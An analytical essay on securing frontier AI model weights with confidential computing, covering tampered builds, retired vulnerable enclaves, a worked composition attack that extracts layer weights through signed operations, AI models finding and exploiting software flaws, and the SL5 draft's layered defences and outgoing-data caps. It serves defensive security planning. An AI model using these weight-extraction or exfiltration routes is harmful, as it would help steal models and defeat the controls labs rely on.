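Many of these flaws would probably work against a confidential deployment, although neither Wiz nor NVD describes such an attack and the summaries of the other flaws don't mention one. NVIDIA advertises that its confidential containers run existing applications without rewriting them, so flaws in those applications would remain. Memory encryption doesn't change how a program inside the TEE handles a malformed image. An attacker might have to adapt the exploit to a virtual machine with fewer tools installed, and some of the flaws require features that a careful lab would switch off.

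The flaws are weaker evidence about the largest AI developers, which often write their own serving software. Outsiders can't count the flaws in private code. A state might steal that code and search it for flaws that independent researchers had no chance to find and report first.

### Tampered builds

The lab may also approve code that someone has deliberately altered. A build system turns source code into the image that runs inside the TEE. An attacker who controls the build system can add code that leaks the weights, the software counterpart of a hardware implant. The lab then computes the hash of the altered image and adds it to its list of approved values, so attestation doesn't reveal the change.

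Russian intelligence carried out a similar attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, in an operation discovered in 2020. The intruders' malware replaced a source file during the build and then restored the original, so SolarWinds' programmers saw clean code. The company signed the compromised software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that build tools can also introduce malicious code. They cite a 2016 security talk showing that developers had been downloading a vendor's tools for building TEE programs over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have substituted malicious tools. Malware in the template for a build machine would spread to every machine the lab made from it.

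An attacker might instead contribute malicious source code. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years gaining trust within the project. Nobody has established who was responsible, but a state could easily sustain an effort that long, and a project with 270 contributors to a single release gives it many chances to add malicious code.

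### Old versions and edited policies

A lab also has to stop its key service from accepting retired versions of the inference code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack that uses a retired version "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". In a rented cloud, the host can choose which version to start. If a lab released a new version every two weeks and never withdrew approval from old ones, after a year an attacker could choose the least secure of 26 versions.

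Withdrawing approval is simple in principle, but a lab with thousands of machines can't replace the software on all of them at once, so it has to approve both old and new versions during the change. Operators also like to keep the previous version available in case the new one fails. The lab can set an expiry date for each approval in case it forgets to withdraw one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an attacker could gain the power to edit the key-release policy, and so decrypt the weights, by deceiving an administrator, taking over their workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider. A mistaken rule in the policy could also release the key to a program outside the TEE, or to a TEE in debugging mode.

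NVIDIA recommends that whoever controls key release should not administer the host or the virtual machine by default. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorise critical operations involving the most sensitive models. A lab could require the same for every policy change and record each change in a separate system. Frequent updates weaken these controls because each new version needs a new approved hash, and an administrator who approves one every two weeks may not check the next one closely.

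### Permitted operations that leak weights together

Flaws in the serving software matter less if the accelerator decrypts the weights itself. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations. A compromised host can still attempt a composition attack, which gets around this requirement by combining signed operations.

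Suppose that a layer of a model contains these four weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Input 2 | 7 | 1 |

A layer multiplies each input by the weights in its row and adds the results. In a layer with two rows, inputs of 1 and 0 therefore produce the first row of weights as the output, and inputs of 0 and 1 produce the second. In normal use, nobody sees these numbers because later layers transform them before the model produces an answer. But a host that submits operations one at a time could supply the chosen inputs, request the multiplication, skip the later layers and request the operation that sends out a result. If the accelerator encrypts results for the user, the attacker can pose as a user. The attacker could extract all the weights of a layer with 16,000 rows in 16,000 such requests, even though every operation had a valid signature.

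Firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, as in the Ascend-CC research design, would stop the host from skipping the later layers. Merging the multiplication and the steps after it into a single GPU program, called a fused kernel, would prevent the host from requesting the intermediate result. Thiergart and colleagues note that a lab can write fused kernels without waiting for its chip supplier to add a feature, but that the kernels may make the system more complex.

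Even a complete sequence of operations can reveal some weights through its outputs. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only ordinary requests to the company's public service. The final layer is a small part of a model, and OpenAI changed the service to make the attack harder. But the result shows that a lab has to check what the approved outputs reveal as well as which operations the host can request.

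### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

AI systems are making it easier to search all this software for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. One of them had been in FFmpeg, a collection of video software, for 16 years. NVD also lists FFmpeg in connection with the image decoder in the vLLM attack. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and software projects instead of releasing it generally, so that they could fix flaws first.

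The company also tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The developer reported these results about its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview separately. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and neither organisation's results involved a confidential virtual machine. Developers have built stronger models since then.

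AI can also help defenders repair flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. A state-level operation could already employ hundreds of specialists, so AI probably adds less to its abilities than to those of a small criminal group. AI might still let the state search every version of a lab's inference code, including versions that would not have been worth a specialist's time. An attacker can also use AI to compare software before and after a fix, work out what was wrong and attack machines that haven't installed the fix, which makes slow updates more dangerous. Anthropic said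 in April that more than 99 percent of the flaws its model had found were still unfixed.

A frontier lab has an advantage over most defenders because it can use its strongest models to examine its own code before outsiders have access to those models. RAND recommends that labs seeking SL5 employ experts to look for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, and AI could do much of this work. The lab benefits most if the code is small and stable, since it might eventually find nearly all the exploitable flaws. If the code changes every two weeks, each release can introduce new ones.

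### Remedies and frequent updates

vLLM's developers went from version 0.14 in early February 2026 to version 0.32 by about late October, or roughly one numbered release every two weeks. New versions support new models, serve existing ones faster and fix security flaws. A lab that stops updating pays more for computing and leaves known flaws in place. A lab that updates immediately has little time to check the changes.

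The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend can run many models, so it might not need frequent changes. They advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers similarly uses a minimal operating system. Leaving out unused code also removes many flaws. But the code that performs the model's calculations also has to read the weights, and this is the code that developers most often change to make models faster. A lab can keep the code that obtains the key stable for a long time, but probably not all the code that handles the weights.

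The lab can also move the riskiest parsing out of the TEE that holds the weights. A separate virtual machine could decode images and video and pass on only simple lists of numbers. An attacker who exploited the decoder might see users' pictures but not the weights. The lab could then update the decoder often without changing the code that reads the weights. The receiving program would still have to check the numbers carefully, since one of the vLLM flaws involved that kind of input.

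In a reproducible build, two parties build the image separately from the same source code and check that the results are identical, so an attacker who controls only one build system can't alter the image unnoticed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging for the TEE. This takes work to set up, but it suits frequent updates because computers can then repeat the comparison for each release. The comparison can't reveal a mistake or backdoor in the source code, and both builds will contain the same malicious code if both parties use the same tampered compiler. Where reproducible builds aren't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, but doing this thoroughly every two weeks would be difficult.

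Memory-safe programming languages prevent a program from writing past the end of its reserved memory. They would probably have prevented the overflow in the vLLM attack and the llama.cpp flaw. They wouldn't have prevented the vLLM flaw that let outsiders in without a password, or the SGLang flaw, in which the server ran an attacker's text as code in Python, which is itself memory-safe. Programmers can also switch off the protection in small sections of code for speed or access to hardware. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in virtual machine software written in a memory-safe language.

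Media decoders and network clients, which change slowly and handle hostile data, are the best candidates for rewriting in a memory-safe language. Google found in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory flaws per line than new code, so frequently changed code benefits most from such a language. But much of the code that developers rewrite for speed runs on the GPU, where they mostly use languages that aren't memory-safe.

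Approved sequences and fused kernels need fresh checks whenever a lab changes how the model performs its calculations. Software can generate the list of approved operations for each release, but someone still has to establish that the new sequence doesn't leak weights. Mathematical proof would give the strongest assurance, but proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Proving that a few GPU programs don't leak data is a narrower task, and AI may make it much faster, but a lab couldn't produce a comparable proof for a whole serving framework every two weeks.

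For its most sensitive model, a lab could freeze the code for months and accept slower service. RAND's proposed inference sites, which run fixed software, have similar limits. The lab would still need a quick way to install urgent security fixes, with reviewers checking only the changed lines. It could keep updating its other models' software every two weeks, provided the key service never releases the sensitive model's key to machines running that software.

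## The reply that it is a necessary layer

Supporters of confidential computing can accept every attack described so far and still argue that a lab needs it. Their argument is about what happens to the weights without it:

1. A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.
2. Homomorphic encryption, which would avoid this, is not practical for a frontier model.
3. Without hardware isolation, every administrator of the machine, and anyone who breaks into it, can read the decrypted weights.
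4. With hardware isolation, an attacker has fewer routes left, and these cost more and are easier to detect.

Therefore a lab that has to keep its weights from a state needs confidential computing as one layer among several.

### Who makes the argument

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, on three conditions that today's products don't fully meet. Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic base their design for serving models on it, but also tell labs to use defence in depth and have specialists attack the system to test it. Pattern Labs calls the technology promising "as part of a security system" for weights.

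*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed six security measures, listing trusted computing for AI accelerators first. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and a lab could ensure that only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI did not expect the technology to be flawless, because the CPU versions had contained vulnerabilities, and it called success "far from given". It wanted a set of controls that would still protect the weights if individual ones failed.

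OpenAI has since linked to that post in a statement on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. In the statement, OpenAI promises to review each model before deployment, because some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* refers to the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" for hardware partners. OpenAI is also designing its own accelerators with the chip company Broadcom, for first use by the end of 2026, so it can influence their security features early. These steps suggest continuing interest but don't show that the protection is in place.

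The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, requires hardware isolation on the accelerators that hold the most sensitive weights. But these endorsements are weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be, because Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, the task force took its security levels from that report, and security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular contributed to the draft.

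### Computing on encrypted weights

Some valuable secrets can stay offline. OpenAI cites the root keys behind web certificates, which their owners can disconnect from the internet and split among several people. But a model is useful only while a computer is multiplying inputs by its weights. RAND (2024) adds that common uses require a model to be available online, which limits how far a lab can isolate it.

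Homomorphic encryption would let the computer do this multiplication without the key. In a toy version, a lab hides the weights 2 and 7 by multiplying each by a secret number, 1,009, to get 2,018 and 7,063. If a user's inputs are 3 and 4, the computer calculates 3 × 2,018 + 4 × 7,063 = 34,306 and sends the result to the lab, which divides by 1,009 to get 34. This equals 3 × 2 + 4 × 7, but the computer never had the real weights.

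The toy version isn't secure, because anyone could look for a number that divides both hidden weights. Real schemes add random noise to prevent this. The noise grows with each operation, and the computer has to run a slow procedure to reduce it before it makes the answer unrecoverable. A language model also uses steps other than multiplication and addition, which the computer has to approximate with long sequences of those two operations.

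A 2024 system called THOR took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. It encrypted the user's text but not the weights, and encrypting both would be slower. A trillion-parameter model is about 9,000 times larger, so if the time grew in proportion, the same GPU would need about two months. With a thousandfold improvement, it would still take an hour and a half. Using more GPUs would help, but not nearly enough for a service that has to answer in seconds.

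Today, a machine must decrypt a frontier model's weights to run it. Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove that requirement. If it became fast enough, it would protect weights from a state far better than confidential computing does, because a captured machine would contain nothing readable. The lab would still have to guard the key and use it to decrypt every answer.

### What isolation takes away from an attacker

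According to NVIDIA, a platform operator runs the physical host, updates its firmware, launches virtual machines, and manages networks, storage, monitoring and incidents. None of this work requires access to the weights. But on an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the host, including an intruder who has stolen one administrator's password, can copy the weights from memory.

Labs can limit the number of such people in other ways. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes identity checks, role-based permissions, separated networks and a key management service. With these controls, not every administrator can read the weights. But they give little protection once someone has taken over the host's operating system, which is when hardware isolation matters most.

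Isolation may not reduce the number of routes open to attackers, but far fewer people can use those that remain. It blocks the easiest route, copying memory from the host, but introduces others, such as forging an attestation.

These routes are harder than copying memory with standard tools. An attacker needs either an unpatched flaw such as Fabricked, which a state may not want to risk exposing, or someone who can attach a device to the memory.

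It is less clear whether the remaining attacks are easier to detect. A lab might notice a server shutting down when someone fits an interposer, but not a forged attestation or a key that a state extracted in its own facilities. Detection depends mostly on measures the lab adds itself.

The need for confidential computing also depends on where the machine is. A lab can't choose or supervise a cloud provider's staff, so hardware isolation is the main technical barrier between those staff and the weights. In the lab's own guarded building, other measures restrict the people who run the machines, so confidential computing is still useful but may not be strictly necessary.

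### False confidence, complexity and lost visibility

Critics worry that a lab will trust the technology too much and neglect other defences. This concern has some basis. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to protecting AI systems, repeats without qualification a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware-based confidential computing closes the gap that lets people with physical access read a model's weights. Their test server used an Intel Xeon 6, which Intel lists among the processors affected by TEE.fail.

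This objection concerns how people use the technology, not whether it works as a layer. A lab can reduce the danger by planning for the isolation to fail, as OpenAI recommends. But managers who read that enclaves are tamper-proof may see no reason to pay for that planning.

Confidential computing also makes a system more complicated. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that more complex systems give attackers more to attack, and that labs would have to simplify their systems radically to reach SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the technology itself from "introduced risks", which a lab creates when it puts the parts together. For example, a lab might build its own key service that checks attestations incorrectly.

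Egan said in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at a 2025 security conference, that hardware vendors and cloud providers were developing the new protocols with little input from the wider security community. Once accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves are available, a lab can avoid some of the complexity by choosing them, because no CPU program would then need a TEE. Otherwise, it has to judge whether removing the host's administrators from the trusted computing base is worth adding an attestation system that could contain mistakes. This seems worthwhile in a rented cloud, but less clearly so at a small isolated site.

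Isolation that keeps an attacker from observing a program also hinders the defenders. TEEs disable breakpoints, traces and counters, which programmers use to see what software is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA also disables detailed timing and profiling on its GPUs when the protection is on, to prevent side-channel leaks. Security software on the host likewise can't detect an intruder who has taken over the inference code inside the TEE. The lab could run monitoring software inside the TEE, but a flaw in that software might expose the weights. The lab can more safely watch from outside for unusual amounts of outgoing traffic or unexpected key requests.

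The lab can still read users' requests, which can reveal attempts to misuse the model or extract its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat model secrecy and user data secrecy as separate goals, so a lab can hide its weights from a cloud provider without hiding the requests from itself. Many companies want to offer both kinds of secrecy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run private services of this kind, and that users still have to trust the systems that monitor for abuse.

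### Slower computing and money for other defences

NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on its B300 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, ran various models on B200 GPUs. Like NVIDIA, they may have an interest in the results.

| Who measured it | Type of work | Effect of turning the protection on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Serving, inputs of 1,024 tokens | 2.0 to 7.5% lower throughput |
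| NVIDIA | Serving, inputs of 8,192 tokens | 1.0 to 3.6% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% lower or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% lower |
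| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 11 to 13% longer, or 24% with less precise numbers |

NVIDIA describes performance as "nearly identical", which fits its results for long inputs better than those for short ones. Averaged over the seven levels of demand it tested, performance fell by 2.8 percent for long inputs and 4.9 percent for short ones.

Much of the performance loss comes from the way the CPU gives work to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits a task. In one model, each step in generating an answer took about 185 submissions, so encryption added more than two milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Programmers can remove most of this delay by bundling the tasks into a single submission, which reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent in a synthetic test.

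Encrypting traffic between GPUs still reduces the speed of these connections by about 10 to 18 percent. This affects training most because the GPUs constantly exchange results. It also slows short answers proportionally more than long ones, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the user's input, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

Both teams tested on single machines. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's server have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter but not for much larger ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, and turning the protection on blocks the usual fast method of moving data between GPUs in different machines. Neither team measured the resulting slowdown.

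If a lab spends $1 billion a year on computers to serve its models, making up for a 3 percent loss would cost about $31 million a year. That money could instead pay for 150 guards, investigators and security engineers at $200,000 each. With standard software and a 35 percent loss, the cost would be $538 million.

There is no well-documented case of a lab cutting guards or vetting to pay for confidential computing, but the concern is reasonable. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3. A lab at that level might gain more from letting fewer employees copy the weights, because hardware isolation doesn't stop people the lab has authorised to have them.

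### How the SL5 draft combines its layers

Thiergart and colleagues place one protected zone inside another. The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work there, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. Inside it, the Weight Enclaves contain only the systems that have to read the most sensitive weights, such as systems for training the model, running it and studying its internal workings.

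Code enters a Weight Enclave only after the lab has tested and signed it. The draft bans interactive programming there, so a researcher can't log in and write a short program that copies the weights. This would slow research on the most sensitive models, but researchers could still try ideas quickly on weaker models in the outer zone. Hardware isolation then protects the weights from the host computers inside the enclave, in case an intruder or a dishonest employee gains control of one.

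The draft sorts staff into five levels according to what they can reach. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and investigators interview the people at the two highest levels and their references. The lab screens people at the top level again every 13 months, and they must report their travel and foreign contacts. At least one of the two people who authorise any operation on the weights must come from the top level. Thiergart and colleagues also count the lab's own AI models as possible insiders, though the draft has no measures aimed specifically at them.

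Sites can be in different cities, with the paired encryption devices from different suppliers protecting the traffic between them. The Weight Enclaves can't connect to one another over a network, so a lab can move weights between them only by carrying encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because the sites would normally exchange updates constantly. The draft speculatively suggests exchanging updates by disk once a day instead.

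OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term that downplays the compromises involved in isolating an AI service, since somebody always needs access to manage the computers. The SL5 Network, for example, is air-gapped but can connect several cities. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether long-distance links can be made secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

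The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless there is a change of course. The layers therefore make up a defence that labs could build but that today's models do not have.

### The limit on outgoing data

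Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave would enforce the cap on outgoing data, so an attacker who had defeated every program inside would still be limited by it. The time a theft would take is the size of the model divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the whole model |
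|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A thief could cut the 93 days to 46 by storing each parameter in 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. If ten Weight Enclaves each had a copy of the model and the thief could take a different tenth from each, the theft would take nine days even without the 4-bit storage. A lab should therefore set the limit for all copies together. The draft doesn't propose a number, and leaves each lab to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

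A limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the answers it has to send out, which is realistic for internal use. A token of plain text takes up about 32 bits. If 500 researchers and AI agents each received 50 tokens per second, their answers would need 0.8 megabits per second, which fits within a limit of one megabit per second.

A public service sending answers to a million people at the same speed would need 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could use that connection could send out the whole model in 83 minutes. Images and video would need far more capacity. In her talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could continue to serve models at all under SL5.

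The draft suggests ways to send out less data. The model's intermediate reasoning could stay inside the enclave, and only the final answer would leave. For research, the most capable model could send out a short plan for an experiment, and weaker models in the outer zone could write the code. These measures would help a lab's internal research more than a public service, whose customers are paying for long answers.

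A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, which takes minutes. A terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The lab has to rely instead on searches, the two-person rule, and encryption with the key kept elsewhere. Guards can't treat every disk as suspicious, because the draft requires labs to use disks for large transfers.

Small secrets also get through, including the key that decrypts the weights. A thief who had one of the encrypted disks would need only that key. Thiergart points out that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Even ordinary answers have some value to a thief, who could use them to train an imitation of the model, and a full megabit per second would carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day.

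### Which layers cover which routes

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each layer helps against each of the five routes around confidential computing. It includes the draft's supply-chain checks and guarded rooms because the other layers depend on them. "Weights only" means the layer would slow the theft of the weights but not of the key.

| Layer | Vendors and keys | Hardware as delivered | Physical surroundings | Isolation mechanism | Inference code |
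|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Some help | Some help | None | Some help | Some help |
| Weight Enclaves with signed code | Little | None | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Guarded rooms, vetted staff and two-person rule | Little | Little | Strong | Some help | Some help |
| Two suppliers of network encryptors | For the encryptors only | For the encryptors only | For cables between sites | None | None |
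| Supply-chain checks | Some help | Some help | Little | None | None |
| Limit on outgoing data | Weights only | Weights only | None | Weights only | Weights only |

The air gap helps against most routes because it keeps outsiders from reaching the machines and keeps implants from contacting their owners. An attacker with a forged attestation, for instance, would also need a way to contact the lab's key service. Signed code helps against some physical attacks, including TEE.fail, because they need control of the host's kernel as well as access to the memory. It gives less protection against flaws in the inference code, since the lab will have signed the flawed version.

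Nothing in the table gives strong protection against a corrupted vendor or altered hardware. The other layers mostly make it harder for an attacker who gains access this way to use it or to get the weights out. A lab using a rented cloud would also lose most of the air gap, the guarded rooms and the limit on outgoing data, so it would depend most on confidential computing there, with the least support from other layers.

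Several layers are valuable only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 40 percent chance of defeating the isolation and a 10 percent chance of defeating the controls on what leaves the site. If these failures are independent, the state has a 4 percent chance of defeating both. Now suppose that half of the successful attacks on the isolation involve a recruited employee who can also switch off those controls. The chance of losing the weights is then 22 percent, which is 20 percent from those attacks plus a tenth of the other 20 percent.

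The limit on outgoing data and the inference code probably fail for different reasons, since a mistake in an image decoder has no effect on a separate device that restricts the connection. Staff are a more likely shared cause of failure. A person at the highest level might be able to approve code, authorise a key release and carry a disk, and the two-person rule requires a state to recruit only one more. Buying encryption devices from two suppliers removes some shared causes, but both companies might use the same software library or be subject to orders from the same government. A lab can look for these weaknesses by counting how many layers each employee, supplier and government could defeat alone.
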